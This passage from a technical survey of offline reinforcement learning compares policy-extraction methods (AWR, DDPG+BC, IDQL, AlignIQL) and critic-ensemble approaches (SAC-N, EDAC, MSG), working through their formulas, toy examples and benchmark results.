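DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and critic, counting near-ties such as hopper as matches. The exception was gc-roboverse, a robot-arm task with camera input, when the critic came from IQL. The widest gaps were on the two ExORL tasks, where exploratory policies collected varied but mostly poor data. On exorl-walker, replacing the IQL critic with a one-step critic barely changed the results, from 99 to 94 for AWR and from 191 to 193 for DDPG+BC, so the extraction method mattered far more there than the critic. On antmaze-large,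 however, every extraction method scored 0 with the one-step critic, whose values failed to carry the reward back through the maze.

Park and colleagues offer three possible reasons for AWR's weakness.

AWR is mode-covering and can only average logged actions, while DDPG+BC can follow the critic's gradient beyond them. On exorl-walker, AWR's actions clustered around zero, and DDPG+BC's spread much further out. If the log consists mostly of poor actions, the best action may lie outside the convex hull of the logged actions, where AWR cannot reach it.

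Exponential weights can leave few effective samples. A transition with weight e^10 counts almost 3,000 times as much as one with weight e^2, though IQL's cap would cut the ratio to about 14. If advantages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, then at β = 3 and without a cap, the effective sample size is about a tenth of the number of transitions. With a standard deviation of 1, it is about 1/8,000 of that number. Park and colleagues found severe overfitting at β = 3 on gc-antmaze-large with 100,000 transitions. DDPG+BC avoids this problem by giving every transition the same weight.

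AWR gives every logged action a positive weight, even a bad one, so it never directly lowers an action's probability. A bad action becomes less likely only if better actions in the same state compete with it for probability. Continuous tasks usually have one logged action per state. If that action has an advantage of −1, its weight is 0.05, but it is still the only action to copy there. A network flexible enough to fit every state separately would copy every logged action, however bad, and AWR would become unweighted cloning.

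Plots of actions support the first of these explanations and training curves support the second, while the third is a theoretical argument. No experiment measures how much each one contributes to the gap in scores.

### What the gradient gives up

Park and colleagues conclude that practitioners should always prefer DDPG+BC to weighted cloning. Their results for return support this, but DDPG+BC evaluates the critic at μ(s), which may be an action that is not in the log, and moves the policy towards actions the critic scores higher. With an IQL critic, the cloning term is the only safeguard against moving towards an overrated action.

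Part of IQL's protection remains because the critic still trains independently of the policy, so the policy can exploit the critic's mistakes but not make them worse. How much it exploits them depends on c. Park and colleagues kept the best setting of c for each combination of data amounts, but did not measure how often the resulting policies left the support. They also studied how policies behave in unfamiliar states, a separate problem covered in a later section.

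*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in TD3-AWR, which multiplies the cloning penalty in ReBRAC, a descendant of TD3+BC, by AWR's weights. The policy is still trained to raise the critic's scores, but the penalty now pulls it most strongly towards the best-rated logged actions. Across nine datasets, TD3-AWR beat ReBRAC at every tuning budget on six and lost to it at every budget on one. It beat IQL at every budget on seven.

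Jackson and colleagues report only return, but a measure of how well the data support the policy's actions would also be useful. At β = 3, a logged action with an advantage of −1 gets only 5% of the usual imitation weight, so where the log contains only poor actions, imitation barely restrains the critic's gradient. TD3-AWR also keeps ReBRAC's critic, which bootstraps from the policy's own actions, so its value estimates lack IQL's protection even though it uses IQL's weights.

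### Choosing among sampled actions

Another way to avoid averaging is to use a more flexible policy distribution. *IDQL* clones the behaviour policy with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action through a series of small corrections. Such a model can represent several separate modes, so in the steering example it would produce actions near −1 and +1, and few in between.

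Putting AWR's weights into the diffusion model's loss did not improve performance. *IDQL* explains this much as Park and colleagues do in their third reason, saying that a very flexible model can raise the probability of every training example regardless of its weight. *IDQL* therefore trains the model without weights and uses the critic only when the policy acts, to choose the action with the highest Q from N sampled actions.

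N now controls how greedy the policy is, as β did. With N = 1 the policy is a plain clone, and a larger N makes it greedier. A larger N also increases the risk of exploiting errors in the value estimates, because the clone is imperfect and a single overrated candidate can be chosen over all the others. If 1% of the clone's samples lie outside the data, the chance that at least one of them is among the candidates is 15% for N = 16, 47% for N = 64 and 92% for N = 256.

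He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignIQL*, observed this kind of decline on AntMaze. Choosing the action with the highest Q from 256 samples per state did badly. They attribute this to out-of-distribution actions, though they did not measure how many the policy chose. Their remedy is to find the policy that IQL's values describe. They require the policy's average Q to equal V(s) and, among the policies that satisfy this, look for the one closest to the behaviour policy.

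The solution again multiplies the behaviour policy by an exponential of Q, but with an inverse temperature that varies from state to state. AWR is consistent with IQL's values only where its β matches that inverse temperature. For the three actions worth 0, 1 and 10, with V at 8.27, the match is at about 0.23. At IQL's β = 3, the exact AWR policy would almost always take the best action, for an expected value of almost 10. This is much greedier than IQL's values imply, which helps if the critic is right but is risky if it overrates the top action.

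The simpler version of AlignIQL draws actions from a diffusion clone and picks the one whose score is closest to V(s), rather than the highest. This rule rejects actions with greatly inflated scores, but also genuinely excellent ones. The results fit that trade-off. AlignIQL averaged 79.1 on AntMaze, against 74.4 for He and colleagues' rerun of IDQL and 63.0 for the published IQL. On locomotion it averaged 75.7, slightly below IDQL's 78.0 and IQL's 76.9. The comparison with IDQL is more informative because both methods use diffusion policies, while IQL uses a Gaussian.

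Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested selection among samples on 30 goal-reaching tasks. Their cloned policy uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns velocities that carry random noise to an action. They trained the clone, froze it, and then used an IQL critic to choose among its samples. This succeeded in 68.49% of attempts, compared with 47.89% when the critic also guided the policy's training. The clone alone succeeded in about 14%.

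An ablation on one puzzle environment suggests that the gain comes mainly from selection, although the paper's title credits decoupling. The coupled policy scored 32.0% there. Using the critic to select among four of its samples raised this to 71.6%, and the frozen clone with 16 samples reached 78.2%. The remaining 6.6-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. Lin and colleagues also chose N, the number of samples, separately for each task based on its success rate, which favours their method. On three of the five AntMaze tasks the best N was 1, which means no selection.

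Sampling too many candidates also lowered performance here. On a task with two cubes, success rose from 5.3% with one sample to 77.1% with four, then fell to 62.4% with 32. Choosing at random from 32 samples gave only 6.7%, so the critic's ranking was clearly still useful with that many candidates.

### Flow policies that learn from the critic

Freezing the clone also limits the critic, which cannot choose an action that the clone rarely proposes. Chen and colleagues address rare good actions by training V partly on the policy's own actions. Their V-loss adds IQL's expectile loss on logged actions, with weight 1 − p, to an ordinary squared error on the policy's actions, with weight p. The policy update copies either a logged action or one of the policy's own, chosen by a coin flip with probability p.

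Over many updates, the coin flip gives the same average gradient as adding the two losses with weights 1 − p and p, so a Gaussian policy would still settle between the modes, although the ISEP paper presents the coin flip as the cure for averaging. A flow policy can keep the modes separate. ISEP averaged 91.5 on locomotion with a flow policy and 84.0 with a Gaussian, compared with 77.0 for IQL. The Gaussian version's lead over IQL suggests that much of the gain comes from the changed training rather than the shape of the policy.

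This method gives up more of IQL's protection than DDPG+BC does, because scores for unseen actions now enter V and, through V, the critic's targets. Chen and colleagues prove that the values stay below the optimum if p is small enough, but the condition is strict. At p = 0.5, one of the two settings that worked best, the estimate from logged actions must be below the optimal value by at least the task's largest possible return. Training diverged at p = 0.9 and above. Their evidence on whether the policy stays within the data's support comes from toy problems and a two-dimensional map of actions on one HalfCheetah dataset. The map shows the policy reaching sparse, high-reward regions, but not how many of its actions fall outside the data.

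In *From Suboptimal to Optimal*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) work with ten-step trajectory segments instead of single actions. An encoder compresses each segment into a latent code, a short list of numbers. A flow model then learns to map the codes of poor trajectories to those of good ones in a single step, with exponential weights from an IQL critic. The method averaged 90.91 on the nine locomotion datasets. Without the critic's weights, the average in the ablation table was 86.46, a drop of 4.45 points, although the paper's text gives the drop as 4.07.

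Lu and colleagues examined support only among the latent codes. Codes from low-return and high-return trajectories overlapped, which suggests that the model does not have to cross a large gap, but this overlap does not guarantee that the decoder produces logged actions. The model also learns its single step by squared-error regression, so if one poor trajectory is paired with several different good ones, the model can learn the average of their codes. The steering problem could then reappear in latent space.

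### Measuring departures from the data

Lin and colleagues measured support most directly, on a task in which a four-legged robot moves a ball. They estimated a region containing 95% of a cloned policy's actions, then measured how often each policy's actions fell outside it. The share was 6.8% for the clone itself, 16.8% for a policy trained with the critic's gradient plus cloning, and 31.3% for one trained with advantage weights. Weighted imitation left the region more often than the gradient method, the opposite of what the derivation of AWR would suggest.

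That result does not show that IQL's own policies stray as far. Lin and colleagues trained their policies with a different critic and tested them in only one environment, after projecting the actions onto two dimensions. Their advantage-weighted policy was a diffusion model with an added weighted squared-error term. This term pulls actions towards averages, so it may itself have pushed them into gaps between modes.

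The measure can also count good imitation as drift. If the best logged actions are rare, they may fall in the 5% that the region excludes, and a policy that copied only those actions would appear almost entirely outside the data. The percentages also don't describe the successful reranked policies, because Lin and colleagues measured them before the critic selected among samples. A clone with 6.8% of its actions outside the region could have a much larger share outside it once the critic picks the highest-scoring candidate.

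## How SAC-N and EDAC penalise actions on which critics disagree

SAC-N evaluates its critics at unseen actions at every update, whereas IQL never does so while learning values. SAC-N computes its targets as SAC does, except that it uses the lowest score from N critics instead of two. EDAC adds a term to the critics' loss so that fewer critics are enough. Neither method imitates the logged actions or estimates the behaviour policy, so all the protection against overrated actions comes from the critics' disagreement.

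### The lowest of N scores

SAC-N gives every critic the same target:

y = r + γ[min_j Q_j(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

Here a′ is a sample from the actor, and the minimum runs over all N critics. The actor then maximises the average, over its own actions in logged states, of

min_j Q_j(s,a) − α log π(a|s)

In the actor's objective, the minimum removes the incentive to move towards an action that only some of the critics rate highly. In the target, it stops an inflated score from spreading to the logged action that led to s′. Bootstrapping compounds the penalties as it compounds errors, so a plan that relies on uncertain actions throughout is penalised far more than one that needs a single such action.

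Taking the minimum penalises unseen actions because the critics disagree more about them than about logged ones. The critics start from different random weights, so they initially disagree about every action. Training pulls them all towards the same target at each logged state-action pair, but not at unseen actions. Suppose three critics score a logged action 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, and an unseen one 2, 5.5 and 9. The unseen action has the higher average, 5.5 against 5.0, but the logged action has the higher minimum, 4.9 against 2.

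In the earlier example of ten worthless unseen actions and one good logged action worth 5, a single critic overrated at least one unseen action enough to beat the good one in about 82% of states. With several critics, an unseen action must score above 5 with every critic to win. If each critic's errors are also independent of the other critics', this happens in about 22% of states with two critics, 4% with three and 0.1% with five.

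An and colleagues used 500 critics on hopper-medium, far more than the handful that should be enough by this reasoning. Real critics share an architecture, a dataset and a target, so their errors are far from independent, and taking the minimum cannot remove an error that all of them make.

### How slowly the penalty grows

An and colleagues describe the minimum as a lower confidence bound, meaning an estimate set deliberately below the average by an amount that depends on the uncertainty. If the critics' scores for an action are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is approximately

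m − c(N)σ, with c(N) = Φ⁻¹[(N − π/8)/(N − π/4 + 1)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For N = 10, the fraction is 9.607/10.215 = 0.941, and 94.1% of a normal distribution lies below 1.56 standard deviations above the mean, so c(10) is 1.56.

The approximation is close to the exact value, which is half the expected gap between the highest and lowest of N normal draws. Halving the gaps listed in Cook (2026), *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives 0.564 for two draws, 1.539 for ten and 2.249 for fifty. The approximation gives 0.60, 1.56 and 2.25.

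The penalty is c(N) times σ, the standard deviation of the critics' scores. On walker2d-expert, An and colleagues found that σ for EDAC's critics was 1.2 for the behaviour policy's actions and 10.5 for uniformly random ones. The table multiplies both values by c(N), assuming that σ doesn't change with N.

| Critics | c(N) | Penalty at σ = 1.2 (logged behaviour) | Penalty at σ = 10.5 (random actions) |
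|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.9 | 16.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 23.7 |
| 500 | 3.03 | 3.6 | 31.8 |

An and colleagues also measured the penalty, the average score minus the lowest, while training SAC-N with ten critics on halfcheetah-medium. Throughout training, it was much larger for random actions than for the behaviour policy's actions. The penalty rose and fell with the standard deviation, as expected from the formula, and the difference in penalty between the two kinds of action grew with N.

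Going from 50 critics to 500 raises c(N) by about a third, and doubling the penalty that ten critics give would take about 670 critics. This slow growth helps explain why some tasks needed hundreds of critics. Upadhyay gives √(2 log N) as a rough guide to c(N), though it is too high at these sizes (3.5 for 500 critics). Upadhyay also points out that the added pessimism is uniform. Extra critics multiply every action's σ by the same larger factor, so in the table the gap between the penalties for random and logged actions grows with N, but the penalty for random actions is always 8.75 times as large.

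When a task needs only a larger multiplier, subtracting a chosen multiple of the critics' standard deviation σ takes less computation than adding critics. *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a coefficient ρ as this multiple. Its results were best at moderate values of ρ and stopped improving beyond a modest number of critics. No multiplier helps with an overrated action when σ is close to zero, because the penalty is then close to zero too.

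### What the critics' disagreement measures

An and colleagues interpret σ as epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from a lack of data. There is an idealised setting in which this is exactly right. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Randomized Value Functions*, consider a problem in which Q is a linear function of a known list of features ψ(s,a). The standard deviation of a Bayesian estimate of Q is then

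√(ψᵀΛ⁻¹ψ), with Λ = λI + Σψψᵀ

where the sum runs over the log and λ sets the strength of the prior. If every action has a feature of its own and λ = 1, an action that appears n times in the log has a standard deviation of 1/√(n + 1). That is 1 for an action the log lacks and 0.1 for one it contains 99 times.

Subtracting this uncertainty guarantees a bound on how far the policy's return can fall below the optimal policy's. The bound depends on the total uncertainty over the states and actions the optimal policy visits, so the logged data must cover good behaviour well but need not cover bad behaviour. SAC-N uses the same idea but lacks the guarantee, because separately initialised neural networks are not draws from a Bayesian posterior.

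Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that ensembles often mix this uncertainty with randomness in the environment. They also object to taking the minimum separately for each action. Suppose one critic scores two actions 6 and 2, and another scores them 2 and 6. A policy that picks each action half the time is worth 4 according to either critic. SAC-N takes the lower score for each action, so it values the policy at 2, below either critic's estimate. Chenreddy and Delage prove that this amounts to guarding against a "box" of possible values, in which every action can be at its worst at the same time.

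Narrower sets of possible values scored higher than SAC-N in some tests on problems with a short list of actions. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with 1,000 logged transitions, SAC-N scored 69 and an ellipsoid fitted around 90% of the critics' estimates scored 97. With 100,000 transitions, the scores were 98 and 104. The correlation between actions explains little of the ellipsoid's gain. A third variant values the policy separately with each critic and takes the lowest total, which would give the 4 in the example. It scored 74 on the small LunarLander log and did slightly worse than SAC-N on CartPole, a pole-balancing task (74 against 76). The ellipsoid also discards the most extreme critics, which may matter more than the correlation.

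### Critics that slope the same way

An and colleagues looked for the reason hopper needed so many critics in the gradient of each critic with respect to the action.

Suppose an action is a single number and two critics both give a logged action the score Q. If both critics have slope +1, they both score an action half a unit higher at Q + 0.5. The minimum is then also Q + 0.5, so there is no penalty and the actor gains by leaving the data. If the slopes are +1 and −1, the scores are Q + 0.5 and Q − 0.5, and the minimum falls to Q − 0.5. Moving half a unit the other way gives the same minimum, so the logged action is the best choice in its neighbourhood.

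With many critics and many action dimensions, the argument runs as follows.

1. Assume that all the critics agree at the logged action a, and that each is roughly linear nearby. At a distance k in the direction w, critic j gives the score Q + k⟨w, g_j⟩, where g_j is its gradient and ⟨w, g_j⟩ is the slope in that direction.
2. The variance of the scores across critics is then k² wᵀVar(g)w, where Var(g) is the covariance matrix of the gradients. Off the data, the critics disagree only as much as their gradients do.
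3. Scale each gradient to length 1. The variance summed over all directions is 1 − ‖ḡ‖², where ḡ is the average gradient. It is zero if all the gradients coincide.
4. Let 1 − ε be the smallest cosine similarity between any two gradients, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. The total variance is then at most ε(N − 1)/N.
5. With d action dimensions, the direction with the least variance has at most a d-th of the total. The variance of the scores at distance k in that direction is therefore at most k²ε(N − 1)/(Nd).

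When ε is small, there is a direction in which the critics hardly disagree, so taking their minimum hardly penalises actions in that direction. The bound applies to the direction of least disagreement, along which Q-values need not rise. The greater concern in practice is that, under the same assumptions, critics can also agree on a direction in which Q-values do rise. If every pair of gradients has a cosine of at least 0.9, then every critic has a slope of at least 0.9 along the average gradient. Half a unit in that direction, even the lowest score is at least Q + 0.45. Adding more critics with equally well-aligned gradients does not reduce this lower bound.

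This picture also suggests why hundreds of critics could help even though c(N) grows so slowly. One critic that slopes downwards in some direction is enough to remove the incentive to move that way. If each critic independently had a 99% chance of sloping upwards, the chance that all of them did would be 61% with 50 critics and 0.7% with 500.

An and colleagues found that SAC-N did worst on hopper-medium when the critics' gradients were most aligned. They measured alignment by the smallest cosine among all pairs of gradients, which is bound to fall as N grows, since 50 critics form 1,225 pairs and 500 form 124,750. The correlation alone is therefore weak evidence. EDAC allows a better test because it can change the alignment while N stays fixed.

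### EDAC's penalty and the full algorithm

EDAC, short for ensemble-diversified actor-critic, penalises the critics for having gradients that point the same way. The penalty is the average over logged pairs of

η/(N − 1) × Σ_{i≠j} cos(∇_a Q_i(s,a), ∇_a Q_j(s,a))

where η is the diversity weight. The bound suggests raising the variance in the quietest direction, but computing that direction at every update is expensive. EDAC raises the total variance instead, which is the same as shrinking the average gradient ḡ.

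An and colleagues defend the substitution by arguing that full diversification spreads the gradients evenly over all directions. This does not follow, because the gradients also average to zero if half point one way and half point the opposite way, which leaves no variance at right angles to them. But even spreading is not needed to stop small steps away from the logged action from raising the minimum, at least to a first approximation. Whenever the scaled gradients average to zero, in every direction at least one critic has a slope of zero or less.

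The complete procedure is short.

1. Start an actor, N critics with different random weights, and a slowly changing copy of each critic for computing targets.
2. Draw a batch of logged transitions (s, a, r, s′).
3. Sample a′ from the actor in each s′ and compute y = r + γ[min_j Q′_j(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)], where Q′_j is the slow copy of critic j. All the critics share this target, which a later section examines.
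4. Update every critic to reduce (Q_i(s,a) − y)² plus the diversity penalty.
5. Sample an action from the actor in each s, and update the actor to raise min_j Q_j(s,a) − α log π(a|s).
6. Move each slow copy a small step towards its critic, and repeat from step 2.

EDAC reduces to SAC-N when η is set to 0, and to SAC when N is also set to 2. EDAC's penalty needs a gradient with respect to the action, so without modification it applies only to continuous actions. For a small set of discrete actions, Chenreddy and Delage instead compare the critics' score differences between actions.

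An and colleagues also tried a more obvious way to diversify the critics. On walker2d-expert, they added a term with weight c (unrelated to c(N)) that raised the variance of the critics' scores at logged actions.

| Method | Return | Average Q | σ, behaviour policy's actions | σ, random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance term, c = 50 | 511 | overflow | – | – |
| Variance term, c = 100 | 20 | −95 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
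| Variance term, c = 200 | 368 | −929 | 10.6 | 15.1 |
| EDAC | 5236 | 392 | 1.2 | 10.5 |

At the lowest weight, the Q-values exploded. At higher weights, the critics disagreed almost as much about logged actions as about random ones, so taking the minimum penalised all actions and the Q-values fell far below zero. EDAC diversifies only the critics' slopes with respect to the action, not their values at logged actions, so the critics can agree on the data and still disagree when the action changes.

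### The 2021 results

An and colleagues compared SAC-N and EDAC with CQL on 18 locomotion datasets. SAC-N averaged 84.5 and EDAC 85.2, while CQL averaged 73.7 in their own runs. Each row below averages the scores for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

| Data | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 14.0 | 27.0 | 23.4 |
| medium | 62.8 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| medium-replay | 69.5 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
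| full-replay | 91.0 | 94.0 | 96.6 |
| medium-expert | 100.3 | 111.3 | 110.6 |
| expert | 104.4 | 107.6 | 110.7 |
| All 18 datasets | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

The ensembles' lead is widest on the medium data, at more than 20 points, and narrowest on the expert and full-replay data. This makes sense because a method has to depart from the logged actions to score well on data from a mediocre policy, but can succeed on expert data by staying close to them. SAC-N averaged 84.5, compared with 16.2 for SAC with its usual two critics. That is a large gain from changing only the number of critics, although An and colleagues chose that number separately for different tasks.

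Adding critics does not improve every algorithm. When An and colleagues added them to CQL, its score on hopper-medium fell from 61.9 with two critics to 43.7 with a hundred. CQL already lowers the values of unseen actions, and taking the minimum over more critics probably made it too conservative.

EDAC's average score is only 0.7 points above SAC-N's, so its main advantage is the smaller ensemble. On the hopper tasks, SAC-N used 200 to 500 critics. EDAC's reported runs used 50, though fewer were enough to match their scores. On HalfCheetah both methods used ten critics, so the diversity term did not reduce the ensemble size.

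The clearest evidence for the gradient diagnosis comes from varying η on hopper with the number of critics fixed at 50.

| Hopper data | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| medium | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| medium-replay | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
| full-replay | 105.6 | 105.4 | 106.3 |
| medium-expert | 46.9 | 110.7 | 109.8 |
| expert | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |

On the medium and expert data, 50 ordinary critics failed almost completely, but 50 critics with diversified gradients matched or exceeded the reference expert. The diversity term was unnecessary on the two replay datasets, which contain more varied actions.

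Setting η too high hurts performance when the logged behaviour is poor. An and colleagues explain that the term makes the policy favour actions close to the data. This agrees with the argument about the average gradient, because fully opposed slopes make every logged action a local peak, including the bad ones. On hopper-random, where nearly all the logged actions are bad, the score was highest at η = 0 and fell with every increase.

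EDAC needed much stronger diversification on Adroit, the simulated hand. On pen-human, which has only 5,000 transitions, SAC-N scored 9.5 with 100 critics, and EDAC scored 52.1 with 20 critics and η = 1000. On pen-cloned, SAC-N scored 64.1 and EDAC 68.2. EDAC scored about 10 on the two door datasets, and both methods scored below 1 on hammering and moving the ball. An and colleagues stopped these runs after 200,000 updates, compared with three million for locomotion, because CQL's performance declined with longer training. They did not test AntMaze.

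### Time and memory

On hopper-medium, which needed the largest ensembles, An and colleagues measured the following costs on one graphics card.

| Method | Critics | Seconds per 1,000 updates | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2 | 21.4 | 1.3 |
| CQL | 2 | 38.2 | 1.4 |
| SAC-N | 500 | 44.1 | 5.1 |
| EDAC | 50 | 30.8 | 1.8 |

Using 250 times as many critics only doubled the running time, because the GPU evaluates them in parallel. At these speeds, three million updates take about 37 hours with SAC-N and 26 with EDAC. EDAC's diversity penalty sums cosines over all pairs of critics, but it can be computed in one pass over the critics because this sum equals the squared length of the summed unit gradients minus N.

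Updates that take less computation do not necessarily lead to faster learning. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL*, reran the methods on identical hardware and timed how long each took to come within two points of its published score. Over the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, the average was 26 minutes for IQL, 158 for SAC-N and 164 for EDAC. EDAC was much faster than SAC-N on hopper-medium, taking 105 minutes against 508, but slower on most of the HalfCheetah datasets, where its ensemble was no smaller than SAC-N's and it needed more updates.

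EDAC can also lose its memory advantage. On Ant, a four-legged robot with more joints to control, EDAC used 2.85 GB with ten critics, while SAC-N used 2.47 GB with fifty. EDAC needs extra memory to compute each critic's gradient with respect to the action.

Nikulin and colleagues also found that the number of critics required for a task depends on how the critics are trained. During training, the critics' disagreement about logged actions levels off, but their disagreement about random actions keeps growing for a very long time. A small ensemble can therefore reach the same relative disagreement as a large one if it trains for longer. Raising the batch size from 256 transitions to 10,000, with a higher learning rate, lets the small ensemble reach that level sooner.

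SAC-N with these larger batches averaged 86.4 on the 18 datasets, slightly above both original methods, using between 2 and 50 critics and no diversity term. Its average time on the nine datasets fell to 40 minutes, though its memory use rose to as much as 5.4 GB. On hopper-medium, 25 critics were enough only after Nikulin and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each critic. Layer normalisation lowered the score by almost 10 points on halfcheetah-medium, where the penalty became too strong.

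These findings make it harder to read σ as a measure of missing data. The critics' disagreement grows while the dataset stays the same, so the penalty on an unseen action also depends on the batch size, the network design and when training stops.

### A limit on uncertainty, not on distance

Policies trained by SAC-N and EDAC choose actions further from the logged ones than CQL's policies do. An and colleagues showed this by drawing 500,000 state-action pairs from each medium dataset and measuring the distance between the logged action and the action each policy took in the same state. They regard this as an advantage, since a method that penalises all unseen actions alike also penalises the good ones. The scores support this view. On halfcheetah-medium, behaviour cloning scored 43.2, CQL 46.9 and SAC-N 67.5, so SAC-N's gain probably came from actions that CQL's policy avoided.

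A large distance from the logged action does not prove that a policy has left the data, because a behaviour policy with some randomness would not repeat the logged action exactly, and the measurement does not separate new actions from others the data already covers. Still, SAC-N does not limit this distance. IQL's Gaussian policy averages logged actions, which keeps its mean within the range they span, whereas SAC-N's actor can choose any action for which the lowest critic score is high. SAC-N penalises disagreement among the critics, so a distant action on which they agree receives no extra penalty, while a sensible action close to the data is penalised heavily if they happen to disagree about it.

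EDAC's diversity term does not change this, because it acts only at logged actions. It makes the critics' slopes differ there, and the justification for it depends on the critics being roughly linear between the logged action and the new one. Further from the logged action, the critics can curve back towards each other, and nothing in the loss prevents this.

Yu and colleagues instead train the critics to disagree about actions sampled from the learned policy in logged states, reasoning that the scores of these actions enter the targets. In their tests, using uniformly random actions did not produce enough pessimism. They also make the last layer of each critic Bayesian, so that one network can supply many different scores and two to five networks are enough. The method averaged 83.9 on 15 locomotion datasets, against 82.9 for EDAC and 82.5 for SAC-N, but on walker2d-random it scored 7.4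 against 21.7 for SAC-N. Training critics to disagree about the policy's actions can penalise good new actions as readily as overrated ones.

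## When a critic ensemble is confidently wrong

SAC-N and EDAC protect the policy only if their critics disagree about actions the data do not cover. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) argues that training every critic on the same pessimistic target builds a weakness into these algorithms.

### Shared and independent targets

With a shared target, all the critics regress on the same number, the reward plus the discounted pessimistic value of the next state. With independent targets, critic j regresses on r + γQ_j(s′,a′), which contains only its own estimate, and the algorithm adds pessimism later, when it updates the policy.

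Whether critics train on independent targets or a shared one changes what their disagreement measures. Suppose the dataset covers a state well, but ten steps later the policy reaches states the data doesn't cover. Critics with independent targets estimate the values of those later states differently, and the differences propagate back through the targets, so the critics also disagree about the earlier state. If the critics share a target, they all learn the same value for the earlier state. Uncertainty about the later states can then only shift that value, and it can raise the value when it should lower it.

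Ghasemipour and colleagues prove this for a fixed policy π, using the average score minus one standard deviation as the pessimistic value.

1. Each round of training fits every critic to its targets at the logged state-action pairs. Critic j's scores at the next pairs, (s′, π(s′)), are then Cy_j + e_j. Here y_j is the list of its targets, C is a matrix of weights that turns fitted values at logged pairs into scores at next pairs, and e_j is what remains of the critic's random starting weights.
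2. With independent targets, y_j is r plus γ times the critic's own scores at the next pairs. Substituting this repeatedly gives scores of B(Cr + e_j), where B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … carries values back through the log.
3. The average over critics is BCr, and the penalty is the standard deviation of Be_j.
4. With shared targets, y is the same for every critic, so the critics differ only by e_j, however many rounds they train. Each round subtracts the standard deviation of e_j from the target, and repeated substitution gives a penalty of B times that standard deviation.

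With independent targets, the errors pass through the backups before their spread is measured, so the result cannot be negative. With shared targets, the spread is measured first and then passes through the backups, where negative coefficients in B could make it negative.

Suppose the coefficients for some action are 1 and −0.5, and the errors they multiply are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. The independent penalty is √(1² + 2²) = 2.24. The shared penalty is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so subtracting it raises the estimate by 1. This increase grows as the critics disagree more about the second pair.

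Negative coefficients come from extrapolation. A straight line through the values at 0 and 1 predicts that the value at 2 is twice the second value minus the first, so the first value has a weight of −1. A table with a separate entry for every state-action pair never extrapolates and has no negative weights. In that case, shared targets give more cautious estimates than independent ones. With coefficients of 1 and 0.5, the shared penalty is 3 and the independent one is still 2.24.

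This excess caution can grow very large on long tasks. If every step adds an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are uncorrelated across steps, then at γ = 0.99 the independent penalty adds up to about 7 and the shared one to 100. If each critic's errors are perfectly correlated across steps, both penalties reach 100. So a shared target can make the estimate too high or far too low, depending on how the network generalises.

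### How far the theorem reaches

The proof covers linear critics and infinitely wide neural networks, which train like linear models. It also requires an exact fit in each round and a sum B that converges. SAC-N and EDAC use ordinary networks, change the policy at every update and take the minimum across their critics. The minimum behaves much like the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation, so the argument probably extends to the minimum, but the theorem does not prove that.

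Ghasemipour and colleagues also looked for the bonus in simulated data. Each run had linear critics, 25 transitions, 30-dimensional states and actions, a discount factor of 0.5, and random rewards and next states. In each next state, the evaluated policy repeated the action logged in the previous state. They simulated 1,000 datasets and discarded those in which B diverged. In 221 runs, the shared penalty turned into a bonus for at least one next pair. This shows that the failure can occur without an elaborate construction. It provides little evidence of how often the failure occurs in practice, because the states did not depend on the actions and a run counted even if only one pair was affected.

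Shared targets worked in another of their toy problems. A point moves along a line from −1 to 1, and the log has no data between −0.33 and 0.33. The policy always steps to the right, so its value should be uncertain to the left of the gap and inside it, but not to the right. Sixty-four critics with independent targets showed this pattern, and shared targets gave nearly the same lower bound.

The toy problem also showed that the theorem is exact in a setting where ensembles measure uncertainty poorly. When the networks became wider in the way the theorem assumes, their disagreement shrank and lost its useful pattern. Ghasemipour and colleagues suspect this is because such networks cannot learn features from the data. A different scaling of the weights, which does allow feature learning, restored the pattern.

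### MSG on the benchmarks

MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients) trains each critic on its own target. The actor then maximises the critics' average score minus four or eight standard deviations. An optional term works like the penalty in CQL.

| AntMaze dataset | IQL (published) | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| umaze-diverse | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
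| medium-play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| medium-diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| large-play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| large-diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |
| Total | 378.0 | 446.2 | 501.8 |

MSG with 64 critics beat IQL on every maze, with its largest lead, 33 points, on large-play. Tuning may explain part of the lead, since Ghasemipour and colleagues picked the best of eight settings for each maze, while IQL used the same settings for all six. But tuning is unlikely to explain a lead as large as the one on large-play. The best setting for that maze left out the CQL term, so the critics' disagreement was the only safeguard against unseen actions. However, 64 separate critics train at about a ninth of the speed of one.

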